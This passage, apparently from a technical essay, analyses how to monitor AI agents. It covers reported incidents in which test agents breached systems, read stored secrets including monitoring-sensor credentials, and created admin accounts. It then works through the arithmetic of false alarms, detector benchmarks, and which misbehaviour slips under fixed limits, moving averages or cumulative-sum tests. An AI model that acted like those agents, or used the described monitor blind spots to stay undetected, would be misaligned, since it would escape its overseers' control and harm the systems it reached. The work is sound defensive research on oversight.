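| OpenAI, July 19 | Unusual identity-related API calls | Not disclosed | Staff began stopping runs after five and a half hours |

OpenAI's August report doesn't specify whether each alert came from a fixed rule or a learned baseline. A port-sweep detector, for example, can compare the number of entry points a machine tries with a hand-set limit or with that machine's past behaviour. The word "unusual" in the description of the July 19 alert is weak evidence of a baseline, as is the word "anomalous" in the name of Google Cloud's token detector.

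ROME's firewall is the clearest case for fixed limits, since a policy violation normally means that traffic broke a stated rule. But the mining alarm could have come from either a list of known traffic patterns or a statistical model, so these incidents can't show which approach is better. They show that general alarms on networks and accounts can catch agent behaviour nobody had foreseen. This evidence deserves some weight because nobody staged the misbehaviour to test a monitor.

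### The gap between alarm and response

The port-sweep alert came 14 days before the agents got into Hugging Face. Stopping that run might not have prevented the breach, because OpenAI launched new runs in July whose agents used a different flaw. But if OpenAI had responded more fully to the message board in June, it might have kept the tests paused until it understood why supposedly isolated agents were cooperating. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

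The delay on July 19 was shorter. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. OpenAI connected the alert to ExploitGym only later, so its staff may not have known which runs to stop when the alert came.

Some of those secrets were credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own monitoring tool. The company doesn't report that they were used to disable the sensors, but an agent that has them might be able to weaken the monitoring before anyone responds to an alarm. Schneider's requirement that a monitor be isolated from the program it watches is hard to meet if the agent can take over the machines around it.

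### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI reduced outbound access from its research environment and said it would monitor the remaining approved connections for intrusions, data theft and unusual volumes. It is also adding sensors on host machines to detect odd workloads and attempts to gain more control, and decoys it calls "deception-based tripwires". Automated probes will regularly test whether the controls still work. The plan includes both fixed limits and anomaly detection, but OpenAI doesn't say how it will set the thresholds.

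The other main change is wider monitoring of chains of thought and tool calls, which OpenAI aims to extend to every workload in which a model has tools. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the paged teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

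OpenAI's own wording leaves it to staff to pause the work over unresolved problems, although CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the pause will be automatic. The company was still developing a system to end evaluations when nobody answers a page, and another to stop every run of a given type at once.

The 30-minute rule makes pausing a run the default, whereas on June 27 staff apparently needed a reason to stop. Under the rule, they would have had to pause that run, because responders had confirmed that the activity was real. On July 19, a pause half an hour after the alert would have come more than two hours before the agents read the stored secrets. However, it is unclear whether the rule covers these alerts, because OpenAI describes it as part of its chain-of-thought monitoring and both alerts came from its security tool.

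OpenAI also claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach. The company made this estimate in hindsight, after using the incident to improve its searches for this kind of behaviour. It does not explain how it reached the estimate or give a false-alarm rate.

The claim is still plausible, because the agents often described their plans openly in their reasoning. They had also been using the new message board for more than two days before they reached Hugging Face's servers. But a page would have helped only if someone had then stopped the agents. The alert on June 27 gave OpenAI two weeks' notice, and the responders who investigated it understood much of what was happening.

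### Incidents that raise no alarm

These cases can't be used to estimate recall. The public knows about ROME because a firewall raised an alarm and the team chose to publish what it found. OpenAI's case came to light partly because a victim detected the intrusion and disclosed it. An agent that misuses a system inside one company without breaking anything or setting off an alarm is much less likely to appear in any report.

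OpenAI's search of old records found that agents had written a file to Artifactory as early as April 20, 68 days before the first alert. On May 26, agents in an unrelated research run used leaked credentials to set up a small relay program on Hugging Face's platform. OpenAI found no evidence connecting the relay to the July attack, and its report mentions no automatic alert about the relay at the time.

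Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically. The most useful entries for judging monitors would be incidents that staff found by accident or in old records, because their alarms missed those.

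## False alarms when misbehaviour is rare and work keeps changing

A company that worries about missed incidents can lower its thresholds. The monitor will then catch more misbehaviour but also raise more false alarms, and somebody has to investigate each one. The share of alarms that are real depends on the monitor and on how often agents misbehave.

### Precision from three numbers

Suppose a company runs *N* sessions. Let *b* be the base rate, *r* the monitor's recall and *f* its false-positive rate. The monitor flags *N* × *b* × *r* bad sessions and *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* harmless ones. Precision is the number of bad sessions it flags divided by the number of all sessions it flags, and *N* cancels out:

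precision = *b* *r* / (*b* *r* + (1 − *b*) *f*)

If 2% of 1,000 sessions are bad, a monitor with a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.2 flags 16 of the 20 bad sessions and 196 of the 980 harmless ones, so only 7.5% of its alarms are real. In a test with equal numbers of bad and harmless sessions, 80% of its alarms would be real.

Better recall would barely improve the monitor's precision. If it caught all 20 bad sessions, its precision would be only 9%, whereas halving the false-positive rate would raise precision to 14%. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1.6%.

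Using odds is a quick way to check such figures. Before any alarm, the odds that a session is bad are *b* to 1 − *b*, or 1 to 49 here. An alarm multiplies these odds by *r*/*f*, which is 4, so they become 4 to 49.

Even a tiny error rate can also create a lot of work if the monitor checks often. Suppose 1,000 agents run around the clock, and a monitor compares each one with a limit every hour and raises a false alarm once in 1,000 checks. That makes 24,000 checks and 24 false alarms a day. If each false alarm takes half an hour to investigate, they would take 12 hours of an analyst's time every day. A 30-day trial on a single agent would give little warning of this, because it has about an even chance of producing no false alarms.

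The same arithmetic applies to fixed limits and profiles. A profile that fires when a count is more than three standard deviations above or below its average would raise about 65 false alarms a day for each measure across the 1,000 agents, even if all the counts followed a bell curve.

### Axelsson's argument

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applied this reasoning to the computer intrusion detectors of the time. The base-rate fallacy is judging a test result by the test's accuracy while forgetting how rare the condition is. Axelsson's example is a medical test that is right 99% of the time for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

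He then imagined a small computer site with a few tens of workstations, one security officer, and a million audit records and two intrusions a day. An intrusion affects about ten records, so he grouped each day's records into 100,000 events of ten records each. Even if the detector caught both intrusions and raised only one false alarm per 100,000 events, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. With a more realistic recall of 0.7, the share would be 58%. At one false alarm per 1,000 events, the officer would get 100 false alarms a day, and about 2% of all alarms would be real.

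Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness depends less on recognising intrusions than on suppressing false alarms. He had no experiments on security officers, so he used research on people who run power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested that most operators have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms are false. He also mentioned old advice to burglars to tackle an alarm system during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. False alarms therefore take up staff time and make staff slower to believe the next alarm.

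He compared published test results with his requirement and found that the anomaly detectors' false-alarm rates were at least ten times too high, though these rates all came from one study of fairly simple statistical methods. The best detector that searched for known attacks came close to the requirement, but such systems detected a much smaller share of attacks they had no description of.

Two methods trained on system calls from privileged Unix programs also came close. Axelsson separated them from his anomaly-detection results, but they resemble the profiles that Forrest and colleagues built for `sendmail`. Those programs did narrow, repetitive work, so the result is more encouraging for an invoice agent than for a coding agent.

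His figure of one in 100,000 applies only to his hypothetical site. A company that checks each session once, at the end, makes far fewer checks and can accept a higher error rate per check. He also assumed that an intrusion affects a single event, and conceded that someone using a stolen identity would probably leave more traces. Similarly, an hourly monitor has several chances to detect an agent that misbehaves for several hours.

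### How rare is misbehaviour?

Reliable base rates for misbehaviour by AI agents are hard to find, because every count omits misbehaviour that nobody noticed. IT Brief Australia reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding trajectories over five months. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts, fewer than one per 10,000 trajectories, and many of these came from staff deliberately testing the monitor. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. OpenAI said the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, which is encouraging, but the report gives no false-positive rate.

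If one session in 10,000 involved misbehaviour, the monitor with a recall of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.2 would raise 2,500 false alarms for every correct one. But misbehaviour can be much more common in other groups of agents. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of ExploitGym agents that OpenAI launched used the message board, which is probably a few percent. The same monitor could therefore be tolerable on those test runs but useless on everyday coding work, so a company has good reason to set separate thresholds for different groups of agents.

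### Detectors tested on plentiful attacks

Researchers usually test detectors on data in which attacks are common. In an October 2026 audit, Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations, including those of TraceAegis, Trajectory Guard, Skynet and TrajAD. In the test sets that mixed good and bad sessions, attacks or other anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the samples. None of the evaluations varied that share. Only four reported a measure that doesn't depend on a single alarm threshold, and six did not test on a second benchmark or data source.

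The team then ran its own tests on AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic sessions involving email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. In the attacked sessions, an instruction hidden in a tool's reply redirects the agent. One detector was a logistic regression that used the number of calls to each tool and ten measures of behaviour, such as session length and reply length. The team set its threshold to flag 80% of the attacked sessions in the training data.

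This detector ranked the sessions fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.879, but at a 2% attack rate its precision was 0.076, or about 12 false alarms for every correct one. Its recall of 0.77 and false-positive rate of 0.19 are close to those in the worked example with 196 false alarms. A recurrent neural network that also read the order of the calls had an AUROC of 0.936, but its precision was still only 0.238.

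Precision also depended on which harmless sessions were in the test. The logistic regression flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of those labelled as hard cases in the benchmark. At the same 2% attack rate, its precision was 0.117 when all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 0.039 when all were hard cases. A company whose agents do a lot of security testing or system administration may well get precision closer to the lower figure.

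The precision formula shows how much the base rate matters for detectors of different quality. The table includes AlignmentCheck, the language-model monitor that reads actions but not replies, and the 150-cluster profile that Zhang and colleagues built.

| Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision, half bad | Precision, 2% bad | Precision, 0.1% bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 77% | 19% | 80% | 8% | 0.4% |
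| Recurrent network | 68% | 4.5% | 94% | 24% | 1.5% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 90% | 17% | 84% | 10% | 0.5% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 88% | 3.8% | 96% | 32% | 2.3% |
| Profile by Zhang and colleagues | 89% | 0.9% | 99% | 67% | 9% |

The rows come from three different datasets, so they can't be used to rank the detectors. The profile's figure may be too favourable, because its harmless and abnormal runs came largely from different collections. Still, it shows that a detector with a low false-alarm rate can be useful when the base rate of misbehaviour is 2%, but produce ten false alarms for every real one when the base rate is 0.1%.

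### When the tools are new

Agents often get new tools, and Abbasi and colleagues tested what this does to a trained detector. They hid a growing share of AgentDrift's 103 tool names at test time, so that the detectors treated those tools as unfamiliar. For comparison, they included a simpler logistic regression that used only the ten measures of behaviour and ignored tool names. The scores are AUROC:

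| Share of tool calls with a familiar tool | Behaviour only | Behaviour and tool counts | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.830 | 0.879 | 0.936 |
| 48% | 0.830 | 0.825 | not given |
| 0% | 0.830 | 0.787 | 0.674 |

The recurrent network was the best of the three detectors and the simplest one the worst when the tools were familiar, but this order was reversed when none of them were. The detector with tool counts no longer did better than the simplest one once about half the calls were to unfamiliar tools.

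False alarms rose even more sharply. The recurrent network flagged 4.5% of harmless sessions when all the tools had appeared in its training data and 74% when none had. For 1,000 sessions with a 2% attack rate, this would mean about 720 false alarms instead of 44. The network had a placeholder for unknown tools, but the placeholder never appeared in training, so its effect on scores was essentially arbitrary and happened to push them towards "attack".

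That fault is fairly simple to fix. When the researchers randomly replaced a fifth of the tool names with the placeholder during training, the network's false-positive rate stayed between 5% and 7%, and its AUROC fell only to 0.794 when none of the tools were familiar. But alarm thresholds also failed for a detector without this fault, which read each step's text and could relate a new tool name to similar ones. When the researchers tested it on a kind of work missing from its training, it raised many more false alarms in three of the five cases and missed many more attacks in the other two.

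Resetting the threshold on 200 unlabelled sessions from the new kind of work, to bring the number of alarms back to its old level, helped only partly. It reduced the logistic regression's false alarms, but the recurrent network then caught only 12% to 27% of the attacks at a 2% attack rate. A company can always get fewer alarms by raising the threshold, but that doesn't make the detector any better at ranking bad sessions above normal ones.

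### A different benchmark

On AgentDojo's recorded runs of five commercial models, the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues had trained on AgentDrift all scored between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. The logistic regression with tool counts flagged 22.4% of the harmless sessions and 22.5% of the attacked ones. The same kinds of detector trained on other AgentDojo tasks scored between 0.74 and 0.996, so the attacks were detectable.

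One reason for the failure is that each benchmark contains accidental clues. The text "2026" appeared in 74% of AgentDrift's harmless training sessions and in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones, so a text detector could score well partly by searching for the year. Zavrak's random split similarly inflated his metadata detector's score.

Meta's AlignmentCheck, which had no training on either benchmark, did much better. It uses a language model to check at each step whether the agent is working towards something the user never requested. With Llama 3.3, an open model, it scored 0.930 on AgentDojo. Its normal rule is to flag a session if any step fails the check. Under this rule, it caught 90% of the attacked sessions but also flagged 17% of the harmless ones. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 0.096.

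If a single step judged bad is enough to flag a session, false alarms become more likely as sessions get longer. If the model wrongly flagged 1% of harmless steps, independently of one another, the rule would flag 18% of harmless 20-step sessions. A better model helps, but not reliably. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, AlignmentCheck's precision on AgentDojo was 0.320 (uncertainty range 0.203 to 0.591). On AgentDrift, the same combination flagged 31% of harmless sessions, and its precision was 0.054. Meta had also evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo, so the AgentDojo results may be a little optimistic.

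The study has several limitations. Most of the detectors were simple ones the researchers built, and another was their own version of a published design, so the results don't measure how well the audited detectors work. AgentDrift is synthetic, the AgentDojo data contained only 392 harmless sessions, and the 2% attack rate is an assumption.

The attackers in the study also didn't adapt to the detectors, so the results are too favourable to the detectors. When the researchers added 1,200 characters to the reply carrying the hidden instruction, the logistic regression's recall fell from 77% to 3%. They didn't check whether the longer reply would still fool the agent. All the attacks were hidden instructions, and none of the detectors monitored process counts or learned what was normal for one particular agent. The study is therefore strong evidence against trusting a detector's score on a single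 benchmark, but weak evidence about fixed limits or profiles.

### What 610 alarms turned out to be

Snowflake's *When software starts taking actions* describes alarms from real work. The data company built a detector that uses language models to read agents' traces, mainly to find people who direct an agent towards hacking or other unauthorised activity. Its reviewers examined 610 sessions that the detector had flagged in internal data:

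| Reviewers' decision | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 |
| Candidate detection | 2 |
| More context needed | 26 |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 |

Only 3.4% of the flagged sessions were confirmed cases, and the share would be 8% even if all the unresolved ones were real. Most false alarms came from legitimate work that resembled an attack, such as security reviews, permission checks and troubleshooting. Snowflake found that neither the technique an agent used nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for knowing the context.

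A monitor that reads content can still raise false alarms. A trace may show that an agent searched for passwords, but whether someone had authorised the search is often recorded elsewhere, in a ticket or a manager's email. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher et al., 2022) argues that, in research, false positives deserve the same close analysis as true ones. Snowflake's review is a good example of how such analysis helps, since a team that knows its false alarms are mostly permission checks can connect the monitor to the records of who may perform them.

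Snowflake warns against treating the figures as the detector's accuracy in production. The detector chose the sample, the reviewers used a conservative standard, and 26 cases remained open. The company doesn't give the number of sessions the detector screened. If it had screened 100,000 harmless sessions, 561 false alarms would be a false-positive rate of under 0.6%, lower than any other detector's in the table of precisions. The review doesn't measure recall, because nobody examined the sessions that raised no alarm. Since the detector reads traces for signs of misuse, its false alarms are no evidence that a profile would raise as many.

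### Whether agents have a normal

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), the network-security researchers Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why companies rarely used machine learning to detect intrusions, although it worked well for spam filters and product recommendations. Part of their answer was that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its examples than at finding things that resemble none of them. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector usually learns only from normal activity and has to treat everything else as suspicious. This assumes that the examples cover all harmless activity, the "closed world" of the title, which isn't true of real networks.

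Sommer and Paxson also pointed out that mistakes do more harm in security. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time, and a missed intrusion can be a disaster. Network traffic also varies widely from hour to hour, even when nothing is wrong. And an analyst needs to know what an alarm means, while an anomaly detector can show only that something was unusual. They didn't think machine learning was hopeless here, and they advised researchers to aim at a narrow, clearly defined threat, to smooth out variation by combining data over longer periods, and to find out what their detector had learned.

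Magallon (2026) argues in *Agentic AI Tooling* that traditional behavioural baselines don't work for AI agents. A web server makes the same system calls and contacts the same machines every day, so a departure stands out. But an agent may take different steps each time it does the same task, and the actions a company would most like to detect, such as running shell commands and opening outside connections, are part of its ordinary work.

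He works for Sysdig, which sells a rule-based alternative, so his view should carry somewhat less weight. The same applies to the opposite view in TechRadar's *Enterprise AI needs a new model for behavioral intelligence*, by an executive at Exabeam, a security vendor. The executive argues that agents need their own baselines because norms for people give wrong results when applied to agents. An employee who is active at 3 am may be worth checking, but an agent may legitimately work all night.

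Magallon's argument is stronger against a profile of exact steps than against broader measures. Two runs of the same task may use different commands but still touch similar files and hosts, which would explain why AgentSpy could usually distinguish runs of different tasks. Zhang and colleagues also got much better results with 150 clusters than with a single average. So agents do seem to have normal behaviour, but it comes in many kinds, and a company would have to keep adding new ones.

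Even a good profile raises false alarms when the amount of work changes. Suppose the invented company's coding agent takes on 50% more work, and its mean rises from 120 to 180 processes an hour, while the standard deviation stays at 40 and the counts follow a bell curve. With the old threshold of 240, the profile would raise a false alarm about once every 15 hours instead of once every 740. If 1,000 agents changed in this way on the same day, perhaps because the company had switched them to a new model, false alarms would rise from about 32 a day to about 1,600.

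The fixed limit of 500 processes would still be eight standard deviations above the new mean. A generous limit therefore works better than an outdated profile as usage grows, but it misses any misuse that involves between 240 and 500 processes. A moving average would adjust within a day or so, but only if the company included the flagged hours in the average before anyone had reviewed them.

Survey evidence on this problem comes mainly from Abnormal AI, which sells behavioural security software. Abnormal AI reports that 46% of respondents felt not at all effective at defining normal agent behaviour. IT Brew reports that 43.6% had difficulty defining it, and puts the sample at 525 people in organisations with more than 1,000 employees. But Help Net Security reports that about two in five respondents rated their organisations very or extremely effective. Respondents were rating their own performance,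 and the survey didn't check their answers against real alarms.

The respondents most often named false positives and the difficulty of defining normal activity as obstacles to wider use of baselines. Just over half said they typically needed at least four hours after detecting an anomaly to finish the investigation and repairs, although that figure covers people and other software as well as agents. Patricia Titus of Abnormal AI told IT Brew that many organisations don't have a good list of their agents or know who is responsible for each. If so, some of the trouble comes from poor record-keeping, which a better statistical method won't fix.

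### Ways to reduce false alarms

Defenders of profiles can answer much of this by using a separate profile for each kind of task. But each profile then has less data behind it, which makes its false-positive rate hard to verify. As a rule of thumb, if a monitor raises no false alarms in *n* independent harmless checks, we can be 95% confident that its true false-positive rate is below 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000, a company needs about 3,000 harmless checks in a row without an alarm.

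One agent that runs all the time and is checked hourly would take 125 days to provide 3,000 observations. If it spends only five hours a week on a particular task, collecting that many for the task's profile would take more than 11 years. A company with hundreds of similar agents can combine their data and collect enough much sooner, but an unusual agent with unusual tasks can't be profiled with much confidence.

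Another way to reduce false alarms is to have a second reviewer check each alarm before anyone acts on it. In the example with 16 real alarms and 196 false ones, suppose the reviewer is a language model that confirms 90% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. About 14 real alarms and 10 false ones would remain, so precision would rise from 7.5% to about 60%. Overall recall would fall from 80% to 72%.

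This works well only if the two stages make different mistakes. Snowflake's false alarms were mostly authorised work that resembled an attack, and a second model reading the same trace might well be misled by the same resemblance. If it confirmed 30% of the false alarms in the example, about 59 would remain and precision would be only 20%. A reviewer who can look up whether the work was authorised should do better, because the first stage didn't have that information.

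A company can also wait for more evidence instead of acting on every alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies in which the defender decides how long to wait before responding to a signal. Suppose the company with 1,000 agents and 24 false alarms a day responded only when the same agent raised two alarms in a day. If the errors were independent, false alarms would drop to about one every four days. In practice, false alarms tend to come in runs, since a big build can last for hours, so the improvement would be smaller. The company would also miss a single upload like the one in hour B, and an agent could do irreversible damage while the company waited.

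Rules against never-events suit Axelsson's argument best, because their false-alarm rate can be close to zero. Suppose such a rule catches only 10% of misbehaviour but misfires in just one harmless session in 100,000. Even if only one session in 1,000 contains misbehaviour, about 91% of the rule's alarms will be real. At the same rate of misbehaviour, the profile by Zhang and colleagues catches nearly nine times as much, but about 91% of its alarms are false. A company could sensibly let the rule stop an agent automatically and use the profile to choose sessions for review.

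Magallon similarly recommends combining rules for actions that are suspicious in any agent with a tightly restricted sandbox whose boundary serves as the baseline. But his example shows how easily a never-event rule can raise false alarms. It triggers a critical alarm when an agent's process opens a file whose name ends in `.env` or whose path contains the word "credentials". Coding projects commonly keep harmless test settings in `.env` files, and a developer may well ask an agent to repair a module called `credentials.py`. He offers the rule only as an illustration, and a company could narrow it to the few files that hold real keys. Until it did, the rule would raise false alarms much as a badly chosen count limit does.

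### Comparing limits and profiles fairly

None of these studies compares fixed limits and profiles on the same agents. Axelsson came closest, but his figures for the two kinds of detector came from different tests, and his signatures described known attacks, not limits on an agent's effects. A fair test would set both monitors to raise the same number of false alarms a week on the same agents, then measure how much misbehaviour each catches before and after the agents' work changes.

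The invented company's test run in hour A, which set off both the fixed limits and the profile, shows why the number of false alarms has to be equal for both methods. The company could prevent the fixed-limit alarm by raising the process limit from 500 to 550, leaving the traffic limit unchanged. In the profile, hour A was ten standard deviations above the mean. Raising the threshold to eleven for every measure would also raise the traffic threshold from 50 MB to 130 MB. The profile would then miss the 60 MB upload in hour B, and catching that upload had been its one advantage over the fixed limits. The company could use different numbers of deviations for processes and traffic, but then someone would again have to set a number by hand for each measure.

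## Misbehaviour that stays inside the limits or the profile

Every threshold allows some misbehaviour below it. With a limit of 200 MB an hour, an agent can send 199 MB in an hour without exceeding it, regardless of what the data are or where they go. A company can calculate this tolerance from the monitor's design before testing, and then decide which gaps to close.

### What fixed limits allow

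The invented company's coding agent normally sends 480 MB a day, but its hourly limit allows 4.8 GB a day, or 144 GB over 30 days. The limit has to be loose because single hours vary widely. Longer totals vary less in proportion, since busy and quiet hours partly cancel out. If the hours are independent, the standard deviation of a 24-hour total is 10 MB × √24, or about 49 MB. A cumulative cap of 700 MB over any 24 hours would be more than four standard deviations above the normal total, and it would cut the permitted daily traffic by 85%. In practice, busy hours tend to come in runs, so the company should check the cap against its own records first.

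A limit on each agent also does little to restrict the total. If 1,000 agents each have the same limit, together they can send 4.8 TB a day without an alarm. The agents on OpenAI's message board likewise sent few messages each but a great many in all. A total across all agents is very sensitive to small changes that many of them share. If the agents acted independently, the company's hourly total would average 20 GB with a standard deviation of only 316 MB, so an extra 2 MB from every agent would raise it by more than six standard deviations. In practice, a product launch can make all the agents busy at once, so the total varies much more. The total is also nearly useless for finding one agent that sends an extra 60 MB, so the company needs both kinds of limit.

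Tracking totals does not help when a single act does the harm, as with the read of the production key in hour C. Such cases need an alarm triggered by the kind of access.

*AgentShield* (2026) describes a system of this type that puts decoy tools and false credentials among an agent's real ones and checks call arguments against lists of permitted values. It reports that no attack evaded detection in 1,728 runs on commercial models, with attackers at three levels of knowledge about the defence. That is encouraging, but researchers wrote the 176 attack prompts themselves, and an automated search might find attacks they didn't think of. The argument checks also depend on the lists being complete.

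### How a moving average follows steady growth

A profile that keeps learning has a different weakness. Suppose a bug makes the coding agent attach all its earlier log files to each hourly upload, so its outbound traffic rises by *d* every hour. The monitor uses the moving average described earlier, in which *a* sets how quickly the average adjusts to new data.

Let *x*ₜ be the traffic in hour *t* and *m*ₜ₋₁ the average just before it. The monitor looks at the gap between them, *g*ₜ = *x*ₜ − *m*ₜ₋₁. After each hour the average rises by *a* × *g*ₜ, which narrows the gap, while the traffic rises by *d*, which widens it:

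*g*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *a*) *g*ₜ + *d*

The gap stops changing when the two effects are equal, that is, when *a* × *g* = *d*. It therefore settles at

*g* = *d* / *a*

If the gap starts at zero, it rises towards this value and never exceeds it. With *a* = 0.1 and growth of 2.5 MB an hour, the gap settles at 25 MB. If the monitor keeps the standard deviation fixed at 10 MB and raises an alarm only when the gap exceeds three deviations, or 30 MB, the alarm never fires. The traffic, which started at 20 MB an hour, reaches 200 MB an hour after 72 hours and crosses the fixed limit in the next hour.

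Updating the standard deviation as well makes the monitor even more tolerant. With a fixed standard deviation, growth of 10 MB an hour would trigger an alarm in the fourth hour. If the standard deviation adapted at the same rate as the average, the gap would peak at about 2.5 standard deviations and then fall towards one, because the gap and the standard deviation both settle at *d*/*a*.

These results assume perfectly smooth growth. If the traffic varied around the trend with its usual standard deviation of 10 MB, growth of 2.5 MB an hour would set off an alarm in roughly three hours out of ten once the gap had settled. Slower growth would still be hard to notice. At 0.5 MB an hour, the traffic would take 15 days to reach 200 MB and would set off perhaps two or three alarms on the way, few enough that a busy analyst could dismiss them as false.

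### Freezing the reference

One fix is to take the mean and standard deviation from a reviewed period and freeze them until a person approves a change. With the mean frozen at 20 MB, the alarm threshold stays at 50 MB, and the alarm fires in hour 13 of the steady growth. A compromise is to let the mean move, but not above a ceiling without approval. With a ceiling of 40 MB, the threshold can't rise above 70 MB, and the alarm fires in hour 21.

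A frozen reference brings back the false alarms that the moving average was supposed to prevent. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, showed this in simulated groups of agents that learned from one another while the correct answers to some questions kept changing. Limits frozen after an early period raised repeated alarms over ordinary learning, while limits based on the latest 200 steps mostly did not. But an agent that turned bad slowly stayed largely within the moving limits. Helm and colleagues also proved that after a sudden, lasting change, a monitor with a moving window is more likely than usual to raise an alarm only until the new behaviour fills the window. The proof assumes that normal readings are independent and keep the same distribution, an assumption they concede did not hold even in their simulations.

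They conjecture that no monitor can accept all legitimate change and also catch every slow adversary. This seems right for a monitor that has only the counts, since a growing workload and the log-file bug can produce the same numbers. Other information can separate them. If the company's scheduling system records how many tasks it assigned, the monitor can track traffic per task, which rises with the bug but not with extra work. This fails when the tasks get bigger, but it removes one common reason for letting the average move.

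The reference period must also be free of misbehaviour. If the log-file bug was already active when the company collected its data, the frozen profile will include it. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar problem in conversations with language models. Performance began to decline at the first turn, so there was no healthy period to use as a reference.

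### Adding up small departures

A three-deviation rule checks each hour separately, whereas a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) test keeps a running total of small departures. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) traces this kind of monitoring to E. S. Page's 1954 work and describes its aim as detecting a change quickly while controlling false alarms. Factories have long used CUSUM. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, says its main use is to detect a gradual shift or trend in a process.

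To look for increases, the monitor first converts each measurement into *z*, its distance from the frozen mean in standard deviations. The statistics program JMP then uses this formula:

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*)

The total starts at zero, and the allowance *k* comes off every hour, so ordinary ups and downs don't accumulate. An alarm fires when the total exceeds a level *h*. SigmaXL, another statistics program, has default settings of *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 5. The log-file bug would produce these totals:

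| Hour | Traffic | *z* | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.5 MB | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 MB | 0.50 | 0 |
| 3 | 27.5 MB | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 30 MB | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 32.5 MB | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 6 | 35 MB | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| 7 | 37.5 MB | 1.75 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 40 MB | 2.00 | 5.25, alarm |

No single hour was more than two standard deviations above the mean. The rules differ greatly in how much extra data the bug sends before the first alarm:

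| Rule | First alarm | Extra data sent by then |
|---|---|---|
| Moving average, three deviations | Never | Unlimited |
| Fixed limit of 200 MB an hour | Hour 73 | 6.8 GB |
| Moving average with a ceiling of 40 MB | Hour 21 | 0.58 GB |
| Frozen mean, three deviations | Hour 13 | 0.23 GB |
| Cap of 700 MB over any 24 hours | Hour 13 | 0.23 GB |
| Frozen mean, cumulative sum | Hour 8 | 0.09 GB |

In this example, the hand-set daily cap works as well as the frozen profile, so looking at a longer period matters more than whether a person or a program chose the number.

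If the hourly counts are independent and follow a bell curve, the cumulative sum raises a false alarm about once in 39 days, compared with about once in 31 for a three-deviation rule that checks only for increases. Yet if the traffic rises by 10 MB an hour and stays there, the cumulative sum still fires sooner, after about 10 hours on average instead of about 44.

The cumulative sum also has a tolerance. A perfectly steady excess of up to 5 MB an hour, half a standard deviation, never accumulates, so up to 120 MB a day can pass without an alarm. The cumulative sum is also worse than the simpler rule at catching one large upload. The 60 MB in hour B would add only 3.5 to the total, too little for an alarm if the total started at zero, so the company should run both tests. The mean also has to stay frozen, because a cumulative sum that takes its reference from recent data absorbs a slow change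 much as any other adaptive monitor does, as Helm and colleagues point out.

*Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) proposes judging detectors by how much harm an attacker can do without raising an alarm, at a given rate of false alarms, rather than by how many sample attacks they catch. Tests that accumulate past departures from expected readings limited this harm better than tests that check one reading at a time. In one trial at a water-treatment plant, a tampered pump kept adding acid despite the controller's command to stop. Both kinds of test had a 1% false-alarm probability, but only the accumulating one detected the attack. The size of the benefit may not carry over to agents, because their workload doesn't follow physical laws as water does, but the measure suits them well.

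*Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) provides some direct evidence from agents. It describes a monitor that predicts each step of a run and adds up the prediction errors using a cumulative sum. Dubey compared this monitor with a simpler one that had no memory, on 1,002 runs with deliberately introduced failures. The monitor with memory detected 9 percentage points more failures when a run had at most three steps left after the failure began, and 40 points more when it had nine or more steps left. Adding up evidence therefore helps most in long runs, where gradual failures have time to develop.

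The settings don't transfer well between models. When Dubey calibrated his monitor on one model and used it on another, it ranked runs about as well as guessing and raised false alarms on 75% of the healthy ones. Recalibrating it on the new model largely fixed this. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, a cumulative-sum rule developed on one model caught only 6 of 18 conversations with planned drift on a second model, and 1 of 18 on a third. A company that changes its agent's model will probably need to collect new reference data before it can rely on the test.

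### Accidents, outside attackers and the agent itself

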